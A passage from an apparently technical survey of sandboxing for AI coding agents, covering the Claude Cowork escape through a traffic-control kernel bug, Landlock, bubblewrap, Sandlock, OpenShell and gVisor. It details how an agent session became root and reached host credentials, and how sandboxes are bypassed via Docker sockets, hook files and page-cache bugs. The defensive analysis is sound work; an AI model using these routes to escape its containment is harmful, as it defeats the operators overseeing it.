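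The bug behind the Claude Cowork case, CVE-2026-46331 or "pedit COW", is in traffic control, the part of the kernel that schedules network packets and, through its `act_pedit` module, edits their contents. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes the flaw as faulty copy-on-write handling. Under copy-on-write, the kernel makes a private copy of shared data before changing it. Here the kernel could write outside the intended area, into the page cache. Copy Fail also let users change the page cache, but through a socket that any process could request without a capability. Changing traffic control rules requires CAP_NET_ADMIN, which a process can get in a user namespace.

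Cybernews lists Fragnesia, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag among the Linux kernel flaws that became public in 2026. Restricting user namespaces would stop only bugs in code that requires a capability a namespace can provide, so it would not stop Copy Fail.

### The Claude Cowork report

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. On 23 July 2026, the company Accomplish AI disclosed SharedRoot, a way for the agent to get out of its sandbox on a Mac and reach the Mac's own files. Cowork ran the agent's commands in a Linux virtual machine. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported that each session had its own unprivileged Linux user and a seccomp filter, and that a background service running as root shared the folders the user had connected.

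The researchers connected one folder and sent the agent a short message. The session created a user namespace and a network namespace, which gave it CAP_NET_ADMIN over its private network. It could then configure traffic control, and the guest kernel loaded the `act_pedit` module. The session used the pedit COW bug in that module to become root in the virtual machine. The agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac without a permission prompt. Accomplish AI's technical chief, Or Hiltch, told The Hacker News that the namespaces "are not the exploit" but gave an ordinary user a prerequisite that normally requires privilege.

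Root in a virtual machine is not usually enough to reach the host, but this machine had the Mac's entire filesystem mounted read-write in a place that only the guest's root could open, so the separate kernel gave no protection once the guest's access controls had failed. The agent could reach whatever the logged-in user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, without attacking the virtualization software.

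Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* explains that part of the agent runs directly on the device, where the application's permission system enforces the rules on connected folders. Code inside the virtual machine was instead subject to the mount's permissions, which didn't restrict the guest's root user.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no specific fix. The latest version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem for most people, but those who run it locally are still exposed. Accomplish AI estimated that the flaw had affected about 500,000 Mac users. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes a separate attack, on Windows, which Anthropic rejected because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. That objection doesn't apply to SharedRoot,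 which began with commands inside the virtual machine.

Several changes would have stopped the exploit. The operator of the guest could have disabled unprivileged user namespaces or used a stricter seccomp filter, either of which would have left the session without CAP_NET_ADMIN. Preventing the kernel from loading modules on demand would have kept the session from using `act_pedit`. Installing the kernel fix would have closed this bug, but Oren Yomtov, the lead researcher, argues that similar bugs regularly appear in traffic control and that a patched system is always "one bug behind" the next.

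The most valuable change is probably to share only the connected folders. Whichever kernel bug the attacker used, this would have limited even a successful attack to files the user had already given the agent. Sharing the whole disk read-only, which Accomplish AI suggests as a minimum, would still have exposed the SSH keys. The researchers also advise stricter limits on the sharing service's own files, so that a session can't tamper with programs the service will later run.

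### The dispute over unprivileged user namespaces

Accomplish AI's first recommendation, to disable unprivileged user namespaces, is common in hardening guides, but it conflicts with how many agents protect their users. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic uses bubblewrap, a small sandboxing program, for Claude Code on Linux. Bubblewrap builds its sandbox from namespaces, and on a typical system it relies on user namespaces to do this without root. Disabling them may remove the sandbox that hides a developer's SSH keys from a malicious build script.

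Defenders of user namespaces argue that without them, a sandboxing program has to be set-user-ID root, so a bug in it can give an attacker root directly. User namespaces also let browsers and container engines avoid privileged helpers. Docker can use them to map root in a container to an ordinary user on the host, though this option is off by default. Capabilities granted to such a container do not apply system-wide, which would block the path to the SMC-D bug.

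Critics cite the record of kernel bugs. The sandbox uses a few well-tested operations, such as mounting directories, but permission to create a user namespace exposes much more of the kernel, including traffic control and firewall code that no coding agent needs. Every program under the account gets this permission, including malware running outside the sandbox.

Both arguments are sound, and which one should prevail depends on the machine. On a laptop, where the agent shares an account with the developer's credentials, an agent without a namespace sandbox could steal them without exploiting a kernel bug, so losing the sandbox would probably be worse than the extra attack surface. In a virtual machine or container that already separates the agent from everything valuable, the agent has less to gain from creating namespaces, and the operator can usually forbid it.

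The bluntest way to restrict user namespaces is a system-wide limit. The setting `user.max_user_namespaces` caps how many each user can create, and a value of 0 forbids them. Debian added its own setting, `kernel.unprivileged_userns_clone`, which can stop only unprivileged users from creating them, and did so by default until Debian 11, in 2021. These settings suit servers whose programs don't need user namespaces, but on a desktop they can also disable a web browser's sandbox.

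Since version 24.04, Ubuntu's AppArmor rules have let an ordinary program create a user namespace but not use capabilities inside it, unless the program has a profile that permits this. An administrator can grant this permission to bubblewrap and withhold it from the scripts that an agent writes. However, bubblewrap starts other programs, and if its profile lets them keep the capabilities, an agent can regain them by running its own code through bubblewrap. The profile has to let bubblewrap set up the sandbox and then confine whatever it starts.

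The third compromise is to block nested namespaces. The runtime lets the sandboxing program create the namespaces it needs, then installs a filter so that nothing inside can create more. The agent's commands keep their restricted view of the files and network, and if the sandbox has also dropped their capabilities, they can't get a new set. Such a filter would have denied the Cowork session its CAP_NET_ADMIN. However, programs that use namespaces for their own sandbox fail inside it. An agent testing a website in Chromium, for example, may have to turn off the browser's sandbox.

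Docker's default seccomp filter blocks calls that bubblewrap needs to create its sandbox, so a bubblewrap-based agent fails to start its sandbox inside a container. Granting the container CAP_SYS_ADMIN makes the filter allow these calls, but the container then holds that capability on the host too. A custom seccomp profile that allows user namespaces without the capability grants much less privilege, though AppArmor may still refuse the mounts. An operator who trusts the container as the boundary can instead keep Docker's filter, run the agent without the inner sandbox, and keep credentials out of the container.

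## Landlock, bubblewrap and the sandboxes built into coding agents

Seccomp filters cannot read file names, so coding agents that run on a developer's own Linux machine protect files with one of two other tools, neither of which needs root. Landlock makes the kernel refuse access to files outside an allowed set. Bubblewrap runs a command in a view of the system where files outside that set are missing or read-only.

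### How a process restricts itself with Landlock

Landlock is a security module, like AppArmor, but an ordinary program supplies its rules. The Linux manual's *landlock(7)* describes it as a way for any process to restrict itself and its future children. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the kernel documentation by the module's creator, sets out the procedure:

1. The program calls `landlock_create_ruleset` and lists the kinds of action it wants to control, such as writing files or opening TCP connections. Landlock will refuse these "handled" actions unless a rule allows them. It leaves almost all other actions alone.
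2. In the same call, the program can set scopes. These stop it from sending signals to processes outside the sandbox, or from connecting to certain sockets that outside processes created. Scopes have no exceptions.
3. The program calls `landlock_add_rule` once for each directory or port it wants to allow. A rule for a directory covers everything beneath it.
4. The program sets no_new_privs, unless it has CAP_SYS_ADMIN in its user namespace.
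5. The program calls `landlock_restrict_self`, which binds the calling thread. Every process the thread creates from then on inherits the restrictions.

No process can undo step 5. A restricted process can add another ruleset, and the kernel then allows an action only if every ruleset permits it. A process can stack at most 16 rulesets, which could matter when an agent starts a tool that starts another tool, each with its own sandbox.

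An agent's runtime would normally create a child process and have the child restrict itself before it loads the shell. The runtime then stays unrestricted. In words, a simple policy looks like this:

```
handle: read, write, execute, create and delete files; open TCP connections
allow under /usr: read, execute
allow under /home/dev/project: read, write, create, delete
allow TCP connections to port 443
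set no_new_privs
enforce the ruleset
start the shell
```

When the shell runs `grep -r timeout src`, the kernel finds `grep` under `/usr` and allows the shell to execute it. When `grep` opens a source file, the kernel goes up from the file through its parent directories, collecting the rights that the rules grant. The rule on the project directory includes reading, so the kernel allows the call. If `grep` tries to open `/home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519`, the kernel finds no rule on the way up and refuses. The kernel resolves the name itself before checking access, so another thread cannot swap the name between the check and the use.

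A working policy needs a few more rules. Most programs read configuration from `/etc`, and compilers write to a temporary directory.

Landlock also limits `ptrace`. A restricted process can trace only processes under the same or tighter restrictions, so a build script cannot attach to the runtime outside the sandbox, even when Yama's `ptrace_scope` is 0. The same check protects the runtime's sensitive files in `/proc`.

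### What each kernel version added

Landlock numbers the versions of its interface (ABI versions), and a program can ask the kernel which one it supports.

| ABI version | First kernel | What a program can newly control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting files |
| 2 | 5.19 | Moving or linking files between directories, which version 1 always refused |
| 3 | 6.2 | Cutting files short (truncation) |
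| 4 | 6.7 | TCP ports, for listening and connecting |
| 5 | 6.10 | Device-specific commands sent through `ioctl` |
| 6 | 6.12 | Signals, and abstract Unix sockets (local sockets with no file path) |
| 7 | 6.15 | Which refusals appear in the audit log |
| 8 | 7.0 | All threads of a process at once |
| 9 | 7.1 | Unix sockets that have a file path |
| 10 | 7.2 | UDP ports |
| 11 | After 7.2 | Setting no_new_privs together with the ruleset |
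| 12 | After 7.2 | Capabilities and types of namespace |

Linux 7.1 includes the rule for sockets with a file path (Linux kernel, 2026), and Torvalds merged the updates for 7.2 on 19 June 2026 (Linux kernel, 2026).

Salaün advises programs to use the features the kernel supports and skip the rest, so that users of old kernels get some protection. Curiosity's *ABI versions* documents a C# library that does this silently. But the same agent with the same settings can then be much less confined on one machine than on another. On Linux 6.1, the port rule in the example above would have no effect. On any kernel before 7.2, a program whose TCP use is limited to port 443 can still send data over UDP to any port.

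Version 12 bears on the dispute over user namespaces because it lets Landlock refuse their creation, as a *Landlock* patch series on the Linux kernel mailing list proposed in July 2026. It can also refuse a capability however the process got it, including from a new namespace. A runtime can therefore let an agent's tools create user namespaces but deny them CAP_NET_ADMIN inside. That would have stopped the Claude Cowork session from configuring traffic control. Linux 7.2 did not yet include these rules, and its documentation, Salaün's *Landlock* (2026), covers features only up to the UDP rules.

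### Gaps in Landlock's rules

Landlock rules can only grant access, so an operator who allows the whole home directory cannot then exclude `.ssh`. To exclude it, the operator has to list the permitted subdirectories one by one. Salaün recommends granting rights as far down the directory tree as possible in any case.

Landlock does not restrict some file operations, including `stat`, `chmod` and `chown`, so a restricted process can still call them on files it may not open. An agent that cannot read an SSH key could therefore learn that the key exists and how large it is, and could make it readable to other accounts on the machine.

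Files that the process opened before it restricted itself also stay usable. A runtime should close everything the shell doesn't need before starting it.

Network rules cover ports but not addresses, so a process allowed to connect to port 443 can reach any web server, including an attacker's. To allow only certain servers, the operator needs a proxy or a supervisor.

Landlock has had bugs too. One let a process gain rights over a directory by renaming or linking files after someone had moved the directory out of a bind mount (a mount that makes an existing directory appear in a second place). Salaün lists the fix among Landlock's errata.

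### How bubblewrap builds a restricted view

Bubblewrap, whose command is `bwrap`, constructs a new file tree for one command and starts the command in it. The following call would run the search with a writable project, a read-only system and no network:

```
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
      --tmpfs /home/dev/.ssh \
      --bind /home/dev/project /home/dev/project \
      --dev /dev --proc /proc --tmpfs /tmp \
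      --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
      grep -r timeout src
```

Bubblewrap works through this in several steps:

1. It creates a user namespace and a mount namespace, along with the PID and network namespaces that the options request. Inside the user namespace it has the capability to mount filesystems, which is why it doesn't need root.
2. It mounts an empty directory tree, held in memory, as the future root.
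3. It applies the options in order. `--ro-bind` makes a host directory appear in the new tree read-only, and `--bind` makes one appear writable. A later mount covers an earlier one, so the empty `--tmpfs` hides the SSH keys, and the project becomes writable although the rest of the disk is not.
4. It switches to the new tree and detaches the old one, so no path leads back to it.
5. It gives up its capabilities, installs a seccomp filter if the caller supplied one, and starts `grep`.

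`grep` can read the system's libraries and the project. The `.ssh` directory looks empty, the network namespace has no connection to the outside, and the runtime has no process ID inside the new PID namespace.

Unlike Landlock, bubblewrap can therefore expose a directory while hiding part of it. However, it depends on user namespaces, which some systems restrict. Landlock needs no namespaces, so it works on those systems.

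A process under Landlock file restrictions cannot mount anything, so bubblewrap fails inside a Landlock sandbox. A runtime that uses both has to start bubblewrap first and apply Landlock inside it.

Programs talk to background services through Unix sockets, many of which have a file path, and the kernel lets a process connect to such a socket even on a read-only mount. If the developer's account may use Docker, a command in the sandbox above could ask the Docker service to start a container with access to the whole disk. The network namespace doesn't prevent this, because it separates only abstract sockets, which have no file path. The sandbox has to hide the socket file, refuse Unix sockets with a seccomp filter, or use the Landlock rule added in version 9.

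### What the coding agents use

Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor sandbox each shell command but not the agent's runtime. NVIDIA's open-source OpenShell sandboxes the whole agent.

Anthropic publishes Claude Code's sandbox as a separate package, sandbox-runtime, which uses bubblewrap on Linux. Commands can write to the working directory and, by default, read most of the disk. Users who want to hide their SSH keys have to add them to a list of denied paths. Otherwise, they depend on the network limits to keep the keys from leaving the machine. Commands have no direct network access. A relay inside the sandbox passes their requests through a Unix socket to proxies on the host, which allow only approved domains. A seccomp filter stops commands from creating Unix sockets themselves. The proxies don't inspect encrypted traffic, so if the user approves a broad domain such as github.com, a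 malicious script can upload stolen data there.

Codex first used Landlock and seccomp, and OpenAI made bubblewrap the default in 2026. Codex lets commands read the whole disk and write to the workspace and temporary directories, and it blocks network access unless the user turns it on. Cursor uses Landlock and seccomp. Landlock cannot deny access to part of an allowed directory, so Cursor places an overlay over the workspace that replaces the files the user has told it to ignore with unreadable copies.

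OpenShell combines Landlock with a seccomp filter inside a container. According to Red Hat, which tested it in July 2026, the agent runs as an unprivileged user with dropped capabilities. Every outgoing connection passes through a proxy that blocks all traffic by default. The proxy's rules can depend on the destination and port, the program that made the connection, and the HTTP method and path.

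| Product | State as of | Primitives on Linux | Writable | Network | Outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Early 2026 | bubblewrap, seccomp | Working directory | Approved domains, through a proxy | File tools, hooks, MCP servers |
| Codex | Spring 2026 | bubblewrap, seccomp | Workspace and temporary directories, except `.git` and `.codex` | Off by default | MCP servers |
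| Cursor | February 2026 | Landlock, seccomp, overlay filesystem | Workspace | Off by default | MCP servers |
| OpenShell | July 2026 | Container, Landlock, seccomp | Paths listed in the policy | Refused unless the policy allows it, through a proxy | The proxy and supervisor |

The last column matters because an agent can act on the machine without running a shell command. Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files run in the runtime, where its permission rules apply but the kernel's sandbox does not. Hooks are commands that a user sets to run automatically, for example after every edit, and they have the user's full rights. MCP servers are separate programs that use the Model Context Protocol to give an agent extra tools, such as access to a database. A local MCP server is an ordinary process under the developer's account, so a bug in one is as serious as a bug in any other program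 there.

Some project files also offer a way out of the sandbox, because programs outside it run the commands in them. If a sandboxed build script can edit the file that defines a hook, or a script that Git runs on each commit, the code it adds will later run without restrictions. Codex therefore keeps `.git` and `.codex` read-only, and sandbox-runtime refuses writes to shell startup files, Git hooks and similar files, even in directories where it otherwise allows writes.

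OpenShell avoids much of this because the file tools, the hooks and any MCP servers the agent starts all run inside the sandbox with it. The sandbox must therefore provide everything the agent needs, including a route to its model.

All three command sandboxes also let a command run outside the sandbox, usually after the user approves it. This keeps the agent useful when a tool needs something the sandbox blocks, but it brings back the weakness of permission prompts.

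### Sandlock's division of work

These products mostly fix their rules before a command starts, but an agent's needs often change while it runs. For example, installing packages requires the network, while running the tests usually doesn't. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox built for such changes. It needs neither root nor namespaces, and it divides its work according to when each decision can be made.

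Sandlock uses kernel rules for decisions that can be made before the program starts. Landlock controls which directories the program can read and write, its scopes, and which TCP ports it can use when the rule doesn't depend on the server. A seccomp filter refuses system calls that the program should never make. The kernel makes these checks without involving another process.

If the answer depends on what the program does, as with a connection that may go only to certain servers, the filter uses seccomp's user notification to pass the call to a supervisor in the parent process. If neither mechanism can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the call.

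Suppose an agent installs packages with `npm install`, and that command then starts the project's test runner:

1. The runtime creates a child process. The child applies the Landlock rules and then the seccomp filter, and waits until the supervisor is ready.
2. `npm` tries to connect to the package registry, and the filter holds the call. The supervisor copies the address into its own memory and compares it with the addresses that it looked up when the sandbox started.
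3. The address matches, so the supervisor duplicates the child's socket and makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the address. This avoids the race that a supervisor risks when it lets the kernel run the original call.
4. `npm` starts the test runner with `execve`. The supervisor passes the program's arguments to a function that the runtime's developer has written. The function recognizes the test runner and withdraws network access for the rest of the run.

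Step 4 is harder to make safe than step 3. The supervisor can make a connection on the child's behalf, but it cannot turn the child into a new program, so the kernel has to carry out the original `execve` and read its arguments again. Before the kernel does so, Sandlock uses `ptrace` to stop every thread and process that could change the memory holding the arguments. It also traces the creation of new processes so that it doesn't miss any. If it cannot do this, for example because Yama forbids tracing, it refuses the `execve`. On a machine with `ptrace_scope` set to 2, an ordinary user could not run programs in a sandbox that uses such a function.

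Even with the race closed, the arguments are only a hint about what a program will do, since an attacker can copy `curl` to another name. Wang and Zheng therefore use the arguments to decide when to tighten the rules, and rely on the rules themselves for containment. The function never receives file names, because Landlock already checks them without a race.

Sandlock can also filter web requests by method and path, using a proxy on the same machine. The proxy can read encrypted requests only if the sandboxed program trusts a certificate that Sandlock supplies. Without that, Sandlock can filter encrypted requests only by the server's address. The operator has to name each server because Sandlock does not accept patterns such as "any subdomain".

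Sandlock has two further features for harm that access rules cannot prevent. It can redirect a command's writes into a separate layer, and the user can then apply the changes or discard them, which would undo a mistaken `rm -rf` inside the project. It can also split a task into stages joined by pipes, each with its own rules. For example, one stage might read private data without network access, while another has network access but cannot open the data. A prompt injection that takes over either stage gains only that stage's rights. The stage with the data can still send anything through the pipe, so the separation depends on how well the developer has divided the task.

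Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a file outside the allowed directories or starting too many processes, and all gave the expected result. The checks show that the rules work as written, but none involved an attacker looking for a way around the supervisor, which handles hostile input with the developer's rights. Python, Node.js, `make` and the test tool pytest ran unmodified once the sandbox could write to their temporary directories.

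Sandlock's memory and process limits rely on its supervisor to count requests, and Wang and Zheng recommend cgroups against a program that tries to exhaust the machine. They also exclude kernel vulnerabilities from their threat model, and recommend a microVM for hostile code from several customers on one machine. Sandlock refuses to start below Landlock version 6, so it requires Linux 6.12. Salaün's best-effort approach would run on older kernels with weaker protection. Refusing to start is safer for an unattended agent, because there may be nobody to notice that rules are missing.

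### What still holds after a container escape

NVIDIA and Red Hat disagree about how much such restrictions guarantee in OpenShell. NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* (2026) claims that container escape techniques cannot bypass Landlock and seccomp. If an agent gets out of its container's namespaces, its Landlock rules still apply. Red Hat objects that Landlock, seccomp and OpenShell's proxy all depend on an uncorrupted kernel. Both companies have a commercial interest in the question, and Red Hat offers the virtual machines that it recommends as the second layer.

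Whether Landlock still protects host files depends on how the agent escapes. If it uses the host directory that runc left open in CVE-2024-21626, it gets past the mount namespace but remains under its Landlock rules, so the kernel refuses to open host files that no rule allows. NVIDIA's claim also holds for CVE-2022-0492, the flaw involving the cgroup file `release_agent`. A process under Landlock file restrictions cannot mount the cgroup filesystem, and it can write to `release_agent` only if a rule allows it.

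NVIDIA's claim is weaker when the agent gets another program to act for it, because Landlock restricts only a process and its descendants. If the agent can reach the Docker service and uses it to start a container, the container descends from Docker and inherits none of the agent's rules. Landlock helps here only if it blocks the agent's connection to Docker by denying access to its socket or port.

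Against a bug that lets a process change kernel memory or the page cache, Red Hat is right. Its engineers ran an exploit for Copy Fail in three pods, which are Kubernetes' units of one or more containers. The pods had the same coding agent and different protection:

| Attack | OpenShell only | Virtual machine only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets to an outside server | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |
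| Copy Fail exploit | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |

For the first attack, the engineers ran the theft command directly in each pod, without relying on the model to fall for a prompt injection. OpenShell's proxy refused the connection, but the virtual machine let it through because sending data is a normal network operation.

Copy Fail succeeded against OpenShell because it altered the copy of a readable file in the kernel's shared page cache. It never opened a forbidden file for writing, so Landlock did not block it. Red Hat demonstrated the damage in an unprotected container by reading the altered file from another pod on the same machine. It also warns that OpenShell's proxy and supervisor share that page cache, so an attacker might alter the programs that enforce the rules.

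Seccomp can still help against a kernel bug, but only if its filter already blocks the feature that contains the bug, which for Copy Fail was AF_ALG sockets. The host kernel enforces Landlock, seccomp and the container's namespaces, so a single kernel bug can defeat all three. NVIDIA's description of Landlock and seccomp as independent of the container is accurate only in the sense that they are separate checks.

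### How many people use a sandbox

There are few public figures on how many people use these sandboxes. In a small survey by Prasakis, 35 of the 68 coding-agent users had never used a sandbox, and 7 had stopped using one. About 60% of those 35 had never considered it, and about a quarter thought it wasn't worth the effort. A third of the respondents worked in security, so developers in general may well use sandboxes even less. But some people may not count a sandbox that their agent turns on automatically.

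The 33 current and former users complained most often about trouble with network ports and having to set up tools and logins again, with eight mentions each. Seven found it slow or difficult to share files with the sandbox. Most of these problems arise when the sandbox has its own filesystem, as a container or virtual machine does. Landlock and bubblewrap can leave the developer's installed tools in place, which is probably part of their appeal to the makers of coding agents.

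The built-in sandboxes also reduce interruptions, because the agent can run a confined command without asking. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Cursor reported in February 2026 that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Both companies measured their own products and reported relative changes, not how many prompts a typical user sees in an hour.

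## gVisor: a second kernel in user space

Landlock, seccomp and namespaces all rely on the host kernel. gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, instead handles the agent's system calls in a second kernel, the Sentry, which runs as an ordinary user-space program on the host.

An operator can use gVisor with Docker or Kubernetes by choosing its runtime, `runsc`, instead of `runc`. To the agent, the result looks like a normal Linux container. One visible difference is the kernel log, which comes from the Sentry rather than the host and contains invented startup messages such as "Searching for needles in stacks".

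### How grep reads a file

Before the agent runs its first command, `runsc` starts a helper process, the Gofer, outside the sandbox. According to *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* (Ranjan, 2023), the Gofer assembles the container's file tree in a mount namespace, then gives the Sentry a file descriptor (a reference to an open file or directory) for each mounted directory. The Sentry runs in an empty directory tree, so it has no path to the rest of the host's files.

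When `grep` searches a source file, the following happens:

1. `grep` calls `openat`. A seccomp filter on its process returns the TRAP verdict, so the host kernel skips the call and sends the thread a signal.
2. gVisor's handler for that signal writes the call's number and arguments into memory that the process shares with the Sentry.
3. The Sentry works out which mounted directory contains the file.
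4. The Sentry makes its own `openat` call to the host kernel, starting from the descriptor that the Gofer supplied for that directory.
5. The host kernel opens the file for the Sentry. The Sentry records it in the list of open files that it keeps for `grep`, and `grep` continues.
6. `grep` calls `read`, and gVisor intercepts this call in the same way. The Sentry reads the data from the host and passes it to `grep`.

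A second seccomp filter, on the Sentry, restricts step 4. It allows `openat` only with an option that makes the host kernel refuse a symbolic link (a file that points to another path). The Sentry also cannot use `..` to reach anything outside the mounted directories.

Until 2023, the Sentry could not open files. It sent the Gofer a message for each file operation, and the Gofer carried it out. This was slow, so gVisor's developers made direct file access, called directfs, the default. Ranjan acknowledges the drawback that gVisor now relies less on its system-call filter and more on Linux's own isolation of filesystems. The change also required giving the Sentry capabilities that the Gofer already held, including CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE and CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH.

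Operators can turn directfs off to get a stricter filter. The developers of Dangerzone, which converts suspicious documents in a sandbox, did this in September 2024 because the tool doesn't need the speed. They turned directfs back on the next month because disabling it caused a problem on systems with Yama's `ptrace_scope` set to 2, including Tails, a privacy-focused Linux distribution.

### The host calls that remain

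The Sentry handles many system calls without making a host call. gVisor's introduction for security researchers gives the example of `getpid`, which returns the caller's process ID. The Sentry looks up the ID in its own process table. If one process in the sandbox waits for another to write to a pipe, the Sentry moves the data itself, but it may call the host's `futex`, which lets a thread sleep until another wakes it. According to Perot's *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor* (2024), `futex` is by far the Sentry's most frequent host call.

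gVisor's *Security Model* sorts the Sentry's contact with the host into three groups. The Sentry communicates with the Gofer and reads and writes the files it gets from it. It makes a short list of other calls, for closing and duplicating descriptors, synchronization, timers and signals. And it exchanges network packets with a virtual network device.

The developers' most recent count of host calls is from November 2019. gVisor (2019) reports 53 for a sandbox without a network and 68 for one with a network, out of about 350 in Linux. The Sentry provided 237 calls to the programs inside it. An earlier log in *Gvisor inside* (2018) shows 55 allowed host calls, none of them for opening files or sockets.

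Directfs has since added `openat`, `mkdirat` and other file calls to the list, so the total is probably higher now. It also varies between sandboxes because, as Perot explains, the Sentry builds its filter at startup based on how it intercepts calls and which features the operator has enabled. Using the host's network code, for instance, requires a looser filter. For many calls, the filter checks the arguments as well as the call number. If the Sentry makes a call outside the list, the host kernel kills the sandbox.

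### Three ways to catch a system call

gVisor calls the component that intercepts system calls a platform. It has had three of them, which affect the speed of the sandbox and the host kernel features it depends on.

gVisor originally used `ptrace` by default to intercept system calls, with the Sentry tracing every program in the sandbox. This worked on any Linux machine but made system calls very slow.

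The KVM platform uses Linux's support for hardware virtualization. The Sentry acts as both the guest's operating system and the program that manages the virtual machine, while the agent's code runs in the unprivileged mode of a virtual processor. System calls go to the Sentry much as they would go to the kernel of an ordinary virtual machine. This is fast on a physical server, but most cloud customers already work inside a virtual machine, where KVM needs nested virtualization (running one virtual machine inside another). Some clouds and processors don't support nesting, and KVM is slower on those that do.

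The third platform, systrap, is the one in the `grep` example, and gVisor's developers built it for these cloud customers. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) describes how they made it faster than `ptrace` in two stages. They first introduced the signal and the shared memory, then removed the signal from most calls. On x86 processors, programs usually make a system call with two adjacent instructions, a five-byte one that loads the call number and a two-byte one that enters the kernel. When the signal handler encounters this pair, gVisor can replace it with a seven-byte jump to its own code, which contacts the Sentry directly. The position that the jump refers to encodes the call number.

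A program gains nothing by avoiding the replaced instructions, because the seccomp filter is still attached and any other attempt to enter the kernel triggers the signal. The shortcut was not available on ARM processors when Bogomolov wrote.

Systrap became the default platform in mid-2023, according to gVisor's *Platform Guide*. As of May 2024, gVisor's documentation said the developers no longer supported the `ptrace` platform and expected to remove it. Systrap still uses `ptrace` on the host to set up the threads that run the agent's programs, but not to handle each system call.

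### What an attacker has to get through

An agent's program must get past the Sentry before it can reach the host's files. A bug in the host kernel's firewall code, for example, doesn't help, because the program's request to change a firewall rule runs the Sentry's code, so the attacker needs a separate bug there. gVisor's developers wrote the Sentry in Go, which checks array bounds and frees memory automatically. This rules out most buffer overflows and use-after-free bugs, which are common in Linux's C code. A few low-level operations bypass Go's checks, and the project confines them to specially named files so that reviewers can find them. The developers also test the Sentry continuously with random inputs.

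Go does not prevent logical mistakes such as a missing permission check, which was the fault in the `release_agent` escape (CVE-2022-0492).

The host kernel still restricts an attacker who takes over the Sentry, through the seccomp filter, an empty directory tree, a user namespace and a small set of capabilities. Directfs added capabilities to that set, but they don't let the Sentry reach files outside the mounted directories. The attacker can read and change whatever the operator has mounted in the sandbox, but would need a second bug, reachable through an allowed host call, to go further.

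gVisor's introduction states that an escape requires exploiting the Sentry and the host kernel together. That holds for bugs in the code behind system calls, but there are exceptions. The agent's programs run directly on the processor, so they can trigger traps and interrupts that the host kernel has to handle. The *Security Model* cites a past flaw, POPSS, that an attacker could exploit this way without any particular system call or file. gVisor also offers little defence against side channels, in which a program infers secrets from the timing or other effects of shared hardware. It leaves those to the host kernel and the hardware. Nor does it help if a bug in containerd starts the container without gVisor.

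### Implementing an interface again or passing it through

When a seccomp filter allows a system call, the host kernel runs it with the program's own arguments. The Sentry instead carries out the operation in its own code, and if it needs something from the host, it makes a new call with arguments it sets itself. An attacker therefore can't pass the host kernel a malformed structure or an unusual option. However, programs can use only the kernel features that gVisor's developers have reimplemented in Go.

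Copy Fail needed AF_ALG sockets. To block them, Docker had to find a rule that didn't break other sockets. In gVisor, a program can get these sockets only if the Sentry implements them. Even an attacker in control of the Sentry couldn't create one on the host, because the Sentry's filter refuses all new sockets unless the operator has turned on host networking.

gVisor's introduction names io_uring and `ioctl` as calls for which a secure filter can be very difficult or impossible to write. gVisor avoids this problem for io_uring by sending calls to `io_uring_setup` to the Sentry. The program never gets a ring in the host kernel, so it can't reach the io_uring code that outside researchers exploited for Google's rewards. It can use only the io_uring operations that the Sentry implements, and has to fall back on ordinary calls for the rest, as it would under Docker's default profile.

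A debugger in the sandbox also cannot attach to anything outside it, because the processes in the Sentry's table are not host processes. A call such as `pidfd_getfd`, which the exploits for CVE-2026-46333 used, runs the Sentry's code and never reaches the host's faulty ptrace check.

The *Security Model* lists raw sockets among the specialized interfaces that the Sentry does not provide. Operators can now enable raw sockets, whose packets pass through the Sentry's own network code. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) describes a bug in the host kernel's network code that an attacker could reach with CAP_NET_RAW. The exploit sent packets over the loopback interface, which carries traffic from a machine to itself. A sandbox has its own loopback interface inside the Sentry, so those packets would not have reached the host. Google's Kubernetes service also removes CAP_NET_RAW from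 gVisor pods unless the user requests it.

An operator can give up some of this isolation for speed. In host networking mode, the Sentry uses the host's network code instead of its own. The program's calls still don't pass through to the host kernel, but the Sentry now needs the host's socket calls. gVisor (2020) warns that these socket calls are a much larger interface than exchanging packets and that the mode weakens the security model.

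Capabilities that the operator grants to a gVisor sandbox apply only in the Sentry, whereas those granted to a default Docker container apply on the host. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, use this to run Docker inside a gVisor sandbox, a setup that requires every capability and raw sockets. An agent can then build and start containers without access to the host's Docker service.

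### Tencent's comparison with ordinary containers

Because gVisor imitates Linux, critics worry that ordinary software will fail in it. The most detailed evidence on this comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) report that Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents by reinforcement learning. In this training, a model works on a programming task, and a test suite usually judges the result. If the sandbox makes a correct solution fail its tests, the training penalizes the model for good work.

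The engineers chose gVisor because it reduces the kernel attack surface, works with Docker and Kubernetes, and runs inside ordinary virtual machines. To check its compatibility, they ran 74,379 tasks from ten datasets under both runc and gVisor. AI agents investigated the differences by comparing logs and reading the source code of gVisor and Linux, then proposed a cause for each failure. Engineers reviewed the proposals and any code changes. The table shows the pass rates for five of the datasets and overall.

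| Dataset | Tasks | runc | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 1,632 | 70.16% | 72.49% | 73.16% |
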